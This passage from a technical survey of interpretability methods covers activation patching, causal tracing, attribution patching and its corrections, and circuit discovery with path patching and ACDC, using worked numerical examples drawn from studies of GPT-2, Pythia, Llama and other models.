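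The head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The counterfactual prompt used "he" instead of "she". Vig and colleagues replaced only the head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words and left its value vectors unchanged. Their head scores therefore measure only the effect of where a head attends. A head that attends to the same word in both prompts but copies different information from it would score zero.

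The effects were concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads together had as much effect as all 144, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them. Vig and colleagues count the coordinates of the residual stream as neurons, so 4% is roughly 400 of 9,984 values. A randomly initialised network showed no such concentration among its heads, so the pattern probably doesn't come from the architecture alone.

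However, the two searches selected components in different parts of the network. The important heads were in the middle layers, while 57% of the selected neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Part of the neuron result follows from the experiment's design. Replacing all 768 embedding coordinates at the occupation's position turns "nurse" into "man", so as a group they are certain to have the full effect. The residual stream also carries a coordinate's value from layer to layer, so the search can count the same information several times. Vig and colleagues saw signs of this in their plots, where a coordinate often had a similar effect in successive layers.

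GPT-2 small has about 8 × 10¹⁴ different groups of ten heads, too many to test them all. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues therefore used two shortcuts to find groups in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the conference version of the study. Top-k selection tests each head once and takes the k heads with the largest individual effects. Greedy selection starts with the head that has the largest effect, then repeatedly tests each remaining head together with those already chosen and adds the one that gives the largest combined effect. Choosing ten heads takes 1,395 tests per prompt with greedy selection and 144 with top-k.

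The extra tests help when components overlap. Suppose heads A and B each have an effect of 0.10 but produce the same change, so together they still give 0.10, and head C independently gives 0.05. Top-k selects A and B for a joint effect of 0.10, while greedy selection takes one of them and then C for 0.15. But greedy selection misses two heads that work only as a pair, because adding either one alone has no effect. If adding components never lowers the total effect and brings diminishing returns, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value, but Vig and colleagues note that their effects don't meet these conditions. Greedy selection took too much compute for neurons, so they used top-k and added neurons in sets of 96.

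They also compared the sum of the individual effects with the effect of patching everything at once. For heads, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other, but the choice of scale could account for much of this gap. If 1,000 neurons each raise a ratio by 0.5%, their individual effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 147, even if they don't interact beyond this multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, a joint effect of 112.3 becomes 4.7, which is fairly close to 4.0. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts, but it makes the case for strong interaction between neurons look weaker.

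### Causal tracing of stored facts

The best-known search over layers and positions is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for the place where a model retrieves a fact. They worked with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. A typical one is "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle". Each trace takes three kinds of run:

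1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers store its activations. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. Over ten draws of noise per prompt, the probability fell to 8.47% on average.
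3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but return one vector, at one layer and one position, to its clean value. The increase in probability over the corrupted run is that vector's indirect effect.

The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. As expected, vectors in the last layers at the final token had large effects. The surprise was a second peak at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. (The appendix gives the restored probability at this peak as 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points.)

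A residual stream vector contains contributions from every earlier block, so Meng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect. They therefore restored ten consecutive layers at a time, and at the subject's last token the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The evidence for the MLPs is therefore about runs of ten blocks, and testing blocks one at a time would have missed this effect.

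In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the later MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention blocks to their corrupted values instead produced no such difference. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

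The average pattern has many exceptions. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". The best layer also differs from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the best vector at the subject's last token separately for each prompt, the average restored probability was 19.5%, well above what any fixed layer achieved. They found a similar overall pattern in models of 6 and 20 billion parameters, and with other distributions of noise. But Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak in the middle MLPs is much lower when the counterfactual is another subject instead of noise. The 2022 finding that there are two peaks is therefore better supported than the heights it reported for them. Meng and colleagues went on to edit facts in a middle-layer MLP, though whether a trace shows the best place to edit is a separate question.

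### Heads that choose the steps of a written deduction

These early searches covered the prediction of a single next word. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applied the same procedure to models that write out a chain of deductions before they answer. Each problem gives some facts and rules. Worked examples in the prompt show a fixed notation in which every step names the premises used, the rule applied and the new fact derived.

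Most tokens in such a chain are easy to predict, so patching at all of them would waste runs. Nguyen and colleagues first recorded the probabilities that four medium-sized open models assigned to each token of the correct chain. The tokens with probabilities below 0.8 were mostly those where the model had to choose a premise, choose a rule, or decide whether to add another premise. They then built pairs of prompts for each decision. To study rule selection, for example, they changed the condition of a rule so that it no longer applied and a different token became correct.

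They restored each head's clean activation in the run on the altered prompt and measured the gain in the probability of the original token. They did this at the altered fact or rule, to test whether the head reads that information, and at the token just before the decision, to test whether it helps make the choice. The reading heads were in earlier layers than the deciding heads in all four models. Rule selection was the most concentrated. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average, and the best heads in the Qwen models raised it by more than 12 points.

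Nguyen and colleagues then checked the ranking on new problems by setting the selected heads to zero. Removing the top reading and deciding heads for one of the decisions, about 1% of all heads, hurt reasoning more than removing a random 3%. Removing the heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, cut the share of correct steps from about half to two thirds to close to zero. On two established logic benchmarks, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% with two possible answers and 29.2% with three, both slightly below chance.

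This second experiment strengthens the study by showing that heads selected on artificial prompts also matter on problems the search did not use. It doesn't show that the heads serve only deduction, since removing all three groups also did considerably more damage than removing random heads on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Some of the damage in all these tests may come from the disruption that zero ablation causes. The search covered only attention heads, so it can't show how much the MLPs contribute.

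### When later components compensate

An indirect effect includes the responses of every later component. If one of them compensates for the change, the effect shrinks, even though the component under test was contributing to the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports a clear example in indirect object identification, where backup name mover heads take over when researchers knock out the main ones.

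There is good evidence that the main name movers produce the answer in an ordinary run. The researchers multiplied the vector for a name by each head's weights to see which tokens the head would promote. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But a search that damages these heads and lets the rest of the network respond gives them a low score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in the measurements described earlier, found that the score was about eight times as high when they held some later components fixed.

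Philosophers call this pattern *preemption*. One person throws a stone at a window while a second stands ready to throw if the first misses. The first throw breaks the window, but the window would have broken without it. Mueller and colleagues trace the logic of interventions to David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. By that test, the window's breaking does not depend on the first throw, and the answer "Mary" does not depend on the name movers. Lewis later extended causation to chains of intermediate events. Holding the backups fixed applies the same idea to a network, because it measures the route the signal actually took and prevents the backups from replacing it.

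Compensation also occurs in other tasks and between whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer often compensated. Ablating one layer affected only a small number of later ones. The effect appeared even in models trained without any form of dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network during training. Other researchers, as in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), use the broader term *self-repair*.

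They found a second source of error in the late MLP layers, which lower the logit of whichever token is currently most likely. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and a late MLP then subtracts 1 (the numbers are invented). Removing the head makes that logit lower when it reaches the MLP, so the MLP might subtract nothing. The logit then drops by only 2, although the head contributed 3. A backup taking over part of the head's task would have the same effect on the score, but here the MLP has only stopped subtracting.

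Other components have small individual effects because many of them share a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small still performs indirect object identification well when researchers knock out any single MLP except the first. When they knocked out all eleven later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task.

### What a high or a near-zero score supports

A high score means that the component's value differs between the two prompts and that the difference changes the output, given everything else the network was computing on that prompt. The component might compute the relevant information or just pass it on. For example, the vector at the final position after the last layer has the largest possible effect, but it only holds the results of earlier computation. A high score also doesn't show that the component has its apparent role in an ordinary run, since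 the backup name movers can outscore the main ones. To establish a role, a researcher needs other evidence, such as what the component attends to and which tokens its output promotes.

Some high scores are also due to chance, and longer lists contain more of them. If all the scores were normally distributed random noise, a threshold of two standard deviations in either direction would still select about 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and about 1,700 of its 36,864 MLP neurons. The highest scores in a noisy list also tend to be overestimates. Measuring the selected components again on new prompts corrects for both problems, and it takes little compute because only a few components remain.

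A near-zero score shows only that changing the component alone, on these prompts and with this replacement, makes little difference to the output. This justifies removing that one component if only the task matters. It doesn't justify also removing every other low-scoring component, as the MLPs in GPT-2 small show. The score also doesn't show that the component is inactive, because its value may be the same on both prompts, its effects may cancel out across prompts, or other components may compensate.

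Researchers can test some of these explanations by trying a new counterfactual prompt or holding later components fixed. Testing components in pairs uncovers simple backups. GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of heads to test, but it has 679 million pairs of MLP neurons. Testing pairs is also not enough when the three main name movers have several backups between them.

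## Estimating many effects at once from gradients

Testing every MLP neuron of Llama-3.1-70B one at a time on 100 pairs of prompts takes about 229 million runs. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation per pair, or 300 passes through the network. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each component's activation. This is nearly true for many components but badly wrong for some, and much of the later work on the method is about detecting and correcting those cases.

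### From an intervention to a slope

In the example with "The key", giving the neuron its plural value had an indirect effect of −0.25. Suppose this swap moves the neuron from 10 to 12. Instead of making the swap, a researcher could compute the gradient, the rate at which the measure changes as the neuron starts to move away from 10. If the rate is −0.15 per unit, the attribution patching estimate for the two-unit move is 2 × −0.15 = −0.30, which is slightly larger in magnitude than the actual effect.

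The general formula comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its tangent line. With the notation used earlier, where m(x, z) is the measure on prompt x with the mediator set to z:

m(x, Z(x′)) ≈ m(x, Z(x)) + ∇m · (Z(x′) − Z(x))

Subtracting m(x, Z(x)) from both sides leaves the indirect effect on the left and its estimate on the right:

estimated indirect effect = ∇m · (Z(x′) − Z(x))

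Here ∇m is the gradient of the measure with respect to the mediator, taken at its original value. If the mediator is a vector, such as a head's output, the dot means that the researcher multiplies each coordinate's change by its slope and adds up the products. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the counterfactual prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, store all activations and compute the output measure.
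3. Run one backward pass from the measure to get its gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two stored activations.

One backward pass is enough because all the slopes describe the same output number. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, starts at the output and works back towards the input, deriving the slope for each activation from the slopes of the activations that depend on it. Only step 4 takes more work as the number of components grows, and it needs one multiplication per component. A backward pass needs roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so 100 pairs of prompts take about as much computation as 400 ordinary runs, whether the researcher wants scores for 80 layers or for millions of neurons.

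*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to earlier work on removing unneeded parts of networks, and the name to a 2022 post by Neel Nanda. It recommends using the formula to rank all components by estimated effect, then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their real effects.

The second step matters because the estimate extrapolates from the unaltered run, without running the network with the altered activation. The calculation doesn't show whether the effect stays linear as far as the new value. Patching the shortlist takes one run per component and reveals which estimates were too high. The main risk is missing a component that has a large effect but an estimate near zero, because it never reaches the shortlist.

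### Two small cases

Two functions of a single activation show how the estimate fails. The first is M(a) = a², with the activation moving from 1 to 3. The second is M(a) = max(0, a), which equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise, with the activation moving from −1 to 2.

| | a², from 1 to 3 | max(0, a), from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 9 − 1 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| First-order estimate | slope 2 × change 2 = 4 | slope 0 × change 3 = 0 |
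| Second-order estimate | 4 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 8 | 0 |
| Average slope along the path × change | 4 × 2 = 8 | ⅔ × 3 = 2 |

The slope of a² rises along the path, so the starting slope gives too small an estimate. Adding the second-order term, which uses the rate at which the slope changes, corrects this exactly. It doesn't help with max(0, a), because the function is flat around −1, so all its derivatives there are zero and give no sign that it starts to rise at zero. The average slope accounts for this rise, because it combines a slope of 0 over the first third of the path with a slope of 1 over the other two thirds.

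The error also depends on the direction of patching. Moving a² from 3 back to 1 has a true effect of −8 but an estimate of −12, and moving max(0, a) from 2 back to −1 has a true effect of −2 but an estimate of −3. A component that the method misses when the researcher damages the original run may therefore score highly when the researcher restores the counterfactual run.

### Flat regions and cancelling effects

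In transformers, the attention softmax, which converts a head's scores into weights, is a common source of flat regions. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first one's score is higher by 8, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. A new key changes the difference to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.003, about 260 times too small, because at the starting point the weight hardly responds to small changes in the scores.

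Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, an open research model. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of the changed weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computing than two forward passes.

Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component directly raises the measure by 5, and later components respond by lowering it by 4.5, so the true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the response by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* counters this by repeating the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that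 responds gives an estimate of 5, which raises the average enough that the component no longer looks negligible.

The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is good but incomplete. In one test on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues highlighted three neurons whose rank improved greatly with the extra passes. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation. The averaged score no longer estimates the patching effect, since a component with an effect of 0.5 can score far higher. The higher score may be useful when later components compensate for an earlier one, as they do for the name movers, because exact patching underrates the earlier component.

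Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tested, including patching components in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* did better still. The advantage shrank only somewhat when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. Averaging over many prompts removed much of the cancellation problem, so they recommend the extra backward passes only for single pairs of prompts. They tested only three single pairs and two larger sets, because measuring the true effects for comparison takes a lot of computation.

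They also give a way to check for components that the ranking missed. The researcher sets aside the top candidates, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average result for subsets that contain a given component with the average for those that don't. If the averages are close, the component's effect is probably small, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on that effect at a chosen confidence level. The check assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

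### Averaging the slope or changing the backward pass

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, uses the average slope along the path, as in the last row of the table above:

(Z(x′) − Z(x)) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(x, Z(x) + t(Z(x′) − Z(x))) dt

In practice the researcher computes the gradient at several points between the two values and averages them. If only one component changes, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

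Applying integrated gradients to each component separately takes more computation than patching each one exactly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. Exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients takes less computation only if all components are changed together, because ten passes then produce every score. But each gradient is then measured while the other components are changing too, so the score no longer describes one component in isolation.

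Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass but changes its rules. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions, which passes the output back through the layers so that the total stays the same at each one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the method as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model that has the same forward pass but a different backward pass. The main changes are:

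- Attention weights count as constants.
- The divisor in each normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, also counts as a constant.
- A neuron's nonlinear function becomes the input times a constant factor, so its slope is output divided by input.
- Where a network multiplies two signals that both depend on the same input, each gets half the gradient.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how well each method's estimated effects correlated with those from activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching, which is no better than guessing. RelP's gains were also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs.

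The case for RelP is mainly empirical, because its rules do not guarantee a better estimate of an intervention's effect. In the two small cases, it does no better than the plain gradient. Treating a² as a product of a with itself gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of 2, even further from 8, and max(0, a) still gives 0. Holding the attention weights constant also stops the gradient from reaching the queries and keys, so RelP misses the effect of a component that acts only by changing where a later head attends. Researchers must choose suitable rules for each architecture, and the direct comparison with activation patching covers only one task.

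GIM (Edin et al., 2025) addresses another property of the softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions that carry the same information. Lowering the weight on one raises the weight on the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient for each score is near zero, even though the head depends on the pair. GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that represents this compensation.

Zhang and Wang's results for GIM are mixed. For the five components with the largest true effects, it had a higher error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may make estimates more accurate for the typical head but less accurate for the heads with the largest effects. Patching one of the two positions exactly would also give a near-zero effect, so GIM has a different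 aim. Zhang and Wang note that its designers meant it for finding faithful circuits, not for estimating single effects.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

When a straight-line estimate of a neuron's effect fails, the error comes mainly from the response of the later layers, so a correction based only on the neuron's own nonlinear function will not fix it. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output. Across three families of models, the path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

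To correct for that response, they add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Let δ be the change in the activation and H the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the measure with one entry for each pair of coordinates:

corrected estimate = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full table would be far too large to compute, but the formula needs only the product Hδ. The researcher computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number. For a² at a = 1, the gradient is 2a. Multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 4a, whose derivative is 4. Multiplying that derivative by the change gives 8, and half of 8 is the missing 4.

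The same quantity gives a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the first estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇m · δ|)

A score far below 1 suggests the straight line is adequate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the move from 1 to 3 under a², R is 1. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

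Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only the components it flags. However, the score and the correction use the same product, so computing the score also gives the correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly or correct in several steps. The stepwise version divides the change into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and second-order term at the start of each. The bound on its error shrinks as 1/K².

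The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact after one token in the prompt has been changed at random.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
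| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in Pythia-410M, where the change in activation was so large that the second-order term overshot. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects the repeated name ranked 7th by true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

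The results on the factual prompts are much worse, with errors of 40 to 50% remaining after every correction. The error for integrated gradients is surprisingly high, because moving each head separately should approach the exact answer. Either ten points are far too few for these prompts or the error has another source.

The compute required depends on how the researcher calculates the product. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about three times as much as a single backward pass, because one product can cover all components at once. They measured 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, against 0.8 for attribution patching. But a product that covers all components combines each one's own curvature with its interactions with all the others, so isolating a component requires a separate product. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*,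 found that one product took as long as about 15 exact patches in Qwen3-8B, with the patches run in batches and the products one at a time. At that rate, patching a component is faster and more accurate than correcting its estimate.

### Using a few exact measurements to correct the rest

Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the extra derivatives with exact patches. Their method, Guided-AP, measures the error of the estimates on a small sample of components and uses it to correct the others. For a single prompt and one layer of MLP neurons, it works as follows:

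1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight neurons from each, 64 in total.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron not yet patched.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest, and use their exact effects.

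The third step helps when most errors have the same sign. In roughly half the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors did. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

Guided-AP had a lower average error than a simple alternative that uses the same computing time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates. In three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons each and 100 prompts per task, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B it was 14% to 18% lower, though only 10 to 40 prompts per task had complete results.

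These gains improve on estimates that were already close. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the simple alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants to know which neurons matter most gains little from the correction. On subject-verb agreement, patching 32 neurons brought the error below 1% in about a third of the time that Guided-AP took.

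On the same subset, Guided-AP also did better than correcting 256 neurons with second-order terms. For IOI, that correction took 18.7 seconds per layer and left a 1.32% error, while Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds and left a 0.95% error. Patching every neuron took 125 seconds.

Another version of Guided-AP corrects a head's average estimated effect across prompts. If the estimate is wrong by a similar amount on every prompt of a task, exact measurements on a few prompts are enough to correct the average for the others. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, then added each head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any patching on the new prompts. These reductions are relative to uncorrected estimates, a weaker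 baseline than the one in the single-prompt tests.

The result doesn't carry over to other tasks. The correction gave no reliable gain on subject-verb agreement, and it raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5. This is probably because the method measures a head only on prompts where its estimate is large, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that the calibration becomes worthwhile after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts, and that patching the largest estimates directly is better for shorter studies.

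### Which mediators suit the method

Attribution patching can score any mediator that has a gradient and a value on both prompts, but its accuracy varies widely with the type of mediator. Zhang and Wang measured the median relative error for several types in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The ranges in the table are across models.

| Mediator | Attribution patching | With one-step correction |
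|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinear function | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| MLP neurons, before the nonlinear function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Whole MLP output (one model) | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 42–45% | 14% |

Heads and neurons suit the method best. Patching a small component usually changes the input to later layers only slightly, so the straight-line estimate has less error. The error also depends on where a neuron is measured, as the two rows for neurons show. Patching a neuron before or after its nonlinear function has the same effect on the network, but an estimate made before the function must also approximate the function itself, so Kramár and colleagues use the value after it.

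Gradient estimates have the largest errors for whole layers and residual stream vectors, which are also the mediators that take the least compute to patch exactly. A researcher can usually patch them directly, although searching every layer and position can take a lot of compute when the prompt is long.

Attribution patching can also score edges and dictionary features. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between estimated and exact effects for about 5,000 features. Scoring any direction the researcher already has takes only one more multiplication. But the method only scores candidates, so it can't by itself find which of the infinitely many directions the network uses.

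The effects of groups of components are harder to estimate, even when the estimate for each single component is exact. The OR and AND circuits described earlier show why. We can give them gradients by writing "A or B" as A + B − AB and "A and B" as AB, for values between 0 and 1. As before, the counterfactual prompt changes both inputs from 1 to 0.

| | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of changing A alone | 0 | −1 |
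| Attribution patching score for A | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the scores for A and B | 0 | −2 |
| Exact effect of changing both | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients score for A, moving both together | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each attribution patching score matches the exact effect of patching that component alone, but the sum of the two scores captures none of the joint effect for OR and doubles it for AND. The difference is the interaction between A and B, which neither score contains. Measuring interactions for every pair takes much more computation, and there can also be interactions among three or more components.

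When both inputs move together, integrated gradients gives scores that sum to the joint effect, because it splits the interaction equally between A and B. It can therefore reveal redundant components that single patching misses. But it gives A the same score in both circuits, so the score doesn't show which kind of circuit A belongs to.

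## Searching for connections and groups of components

A ranked list of components looks the same whether they act through one another or independently. Suppose damaging head A alone lowers the logit difference by 2, and so does damaging head B alone. If A acts only by sending its output to B, damaging both still lowers the difference by 2. If they contribute independently, damaging both lowers it by 4. The survey by Mueller and colleagues treats a mechanism as a chain of causes from the input to the output, so describing a mechanism requires finding the connections as well as the components.

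### Edges, circuits and faithfulness

The residual stream is a running sum, so every component has a direct connection, called an edge, to every later component that reads the stream. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that a researcher claims carries out a task.

To test such a claim, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the network on the original prompt but put counterfactual values on all the edges outside the circuit. Each component v then receives

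input to v = Σ over u of [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

Here i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. z′(u) is the stored output of u on the counterfactual prompt, and z(u) is its output in the current run, which may differ from its output on the original prompt because u's own input has changed. If every i is 1, the network runs as usual on the original prompt, and if every i is 0, it behaves as it does on the counterfactual prompt.

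Faithfulness compares the result with those two extremes. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full network) − m(all ablated))

In the example with "The key", the full network gave p(is) − p(are) = 0.40, and replacing everything with values from "The keys" gave −0.35. If a circuit gives 0.25, its faithfulness is (0.25 + 0.35) / (0.40 + 0.35) = 0.80. If it gives 0.55, perhaps because it omits a component that favours "are", its faithfulness is 1.2. That circuit does the task better than the network, but it describes the network less accurately than a circuit that scores 1. A score of 1 can also be misleading when it is an average over prompts, because the circuit may overshoot on some prompts and fall short on others.

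Some studies test a circuit by keeping every edge that leaves its components, including edges the search rejected. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared this with keeping only the selected edges. Their models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A study that reports a small number of edges but keeps all the edges leaving the same components has therefore tested a much larger circuit than it reports.

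### Isolating one route

Path patching measures the effect of a chosen route through the network. For the edge from head A to head B, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Take B's input on the original prompt, subtract A's original output and add its counterfactual output. Compute what B would output from this input.
3. Run the original prompt again with B set to that output, let everything after B respond, and measure the change.

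For example, if B's input is (3, 1) and A's output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), the new input is (2, 3).

*Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. It let the MLPs between two heads respond to each patch, so its routes between heads include paths through MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any set of paths, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts. Path patching measures the effect of a route exactly, but a researcher has to choose which routes to test, and the IOI circuit alone has 1,041 edges in the version that later studies use as a reference.

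### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, makes those decisions by a fixed rule. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with the full network, choose a threshold τ, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first component and one of the edges that enter it. Put the counterfactual value on that edge and run the network on all the prompts.
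3. Compute how much this increases the KL divergence between the full network's output and the output of the reduced network. If the increase is below τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then for the next component, leaving all earlier removals in place.

ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so it can detect that an edge has become important after its backup has been removed. In GPT-2 small, when the task was to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had earlier traced by hand.

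The size of the circuit depends on τ. Conmy and colleagues show this for a small model that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The logit difference below is the average amount by which the right name's logit exceeds those of wrong names.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from full network | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
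| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Traced by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one that researchers had traced by hand, but both favour a wrong name on average, so neither reproduces the behaviour. Those researchers had no software for testing individual edges. Agreement with a hand-made circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has worked, although early comparisons of search methods relied on it.

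The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.095, ACDC removed 1,343 edges, so the rule would have allowed the KL divergence to reach almost 128. The actual value was 1.2, but a researcher can only find this out by measuring the finished circuit.

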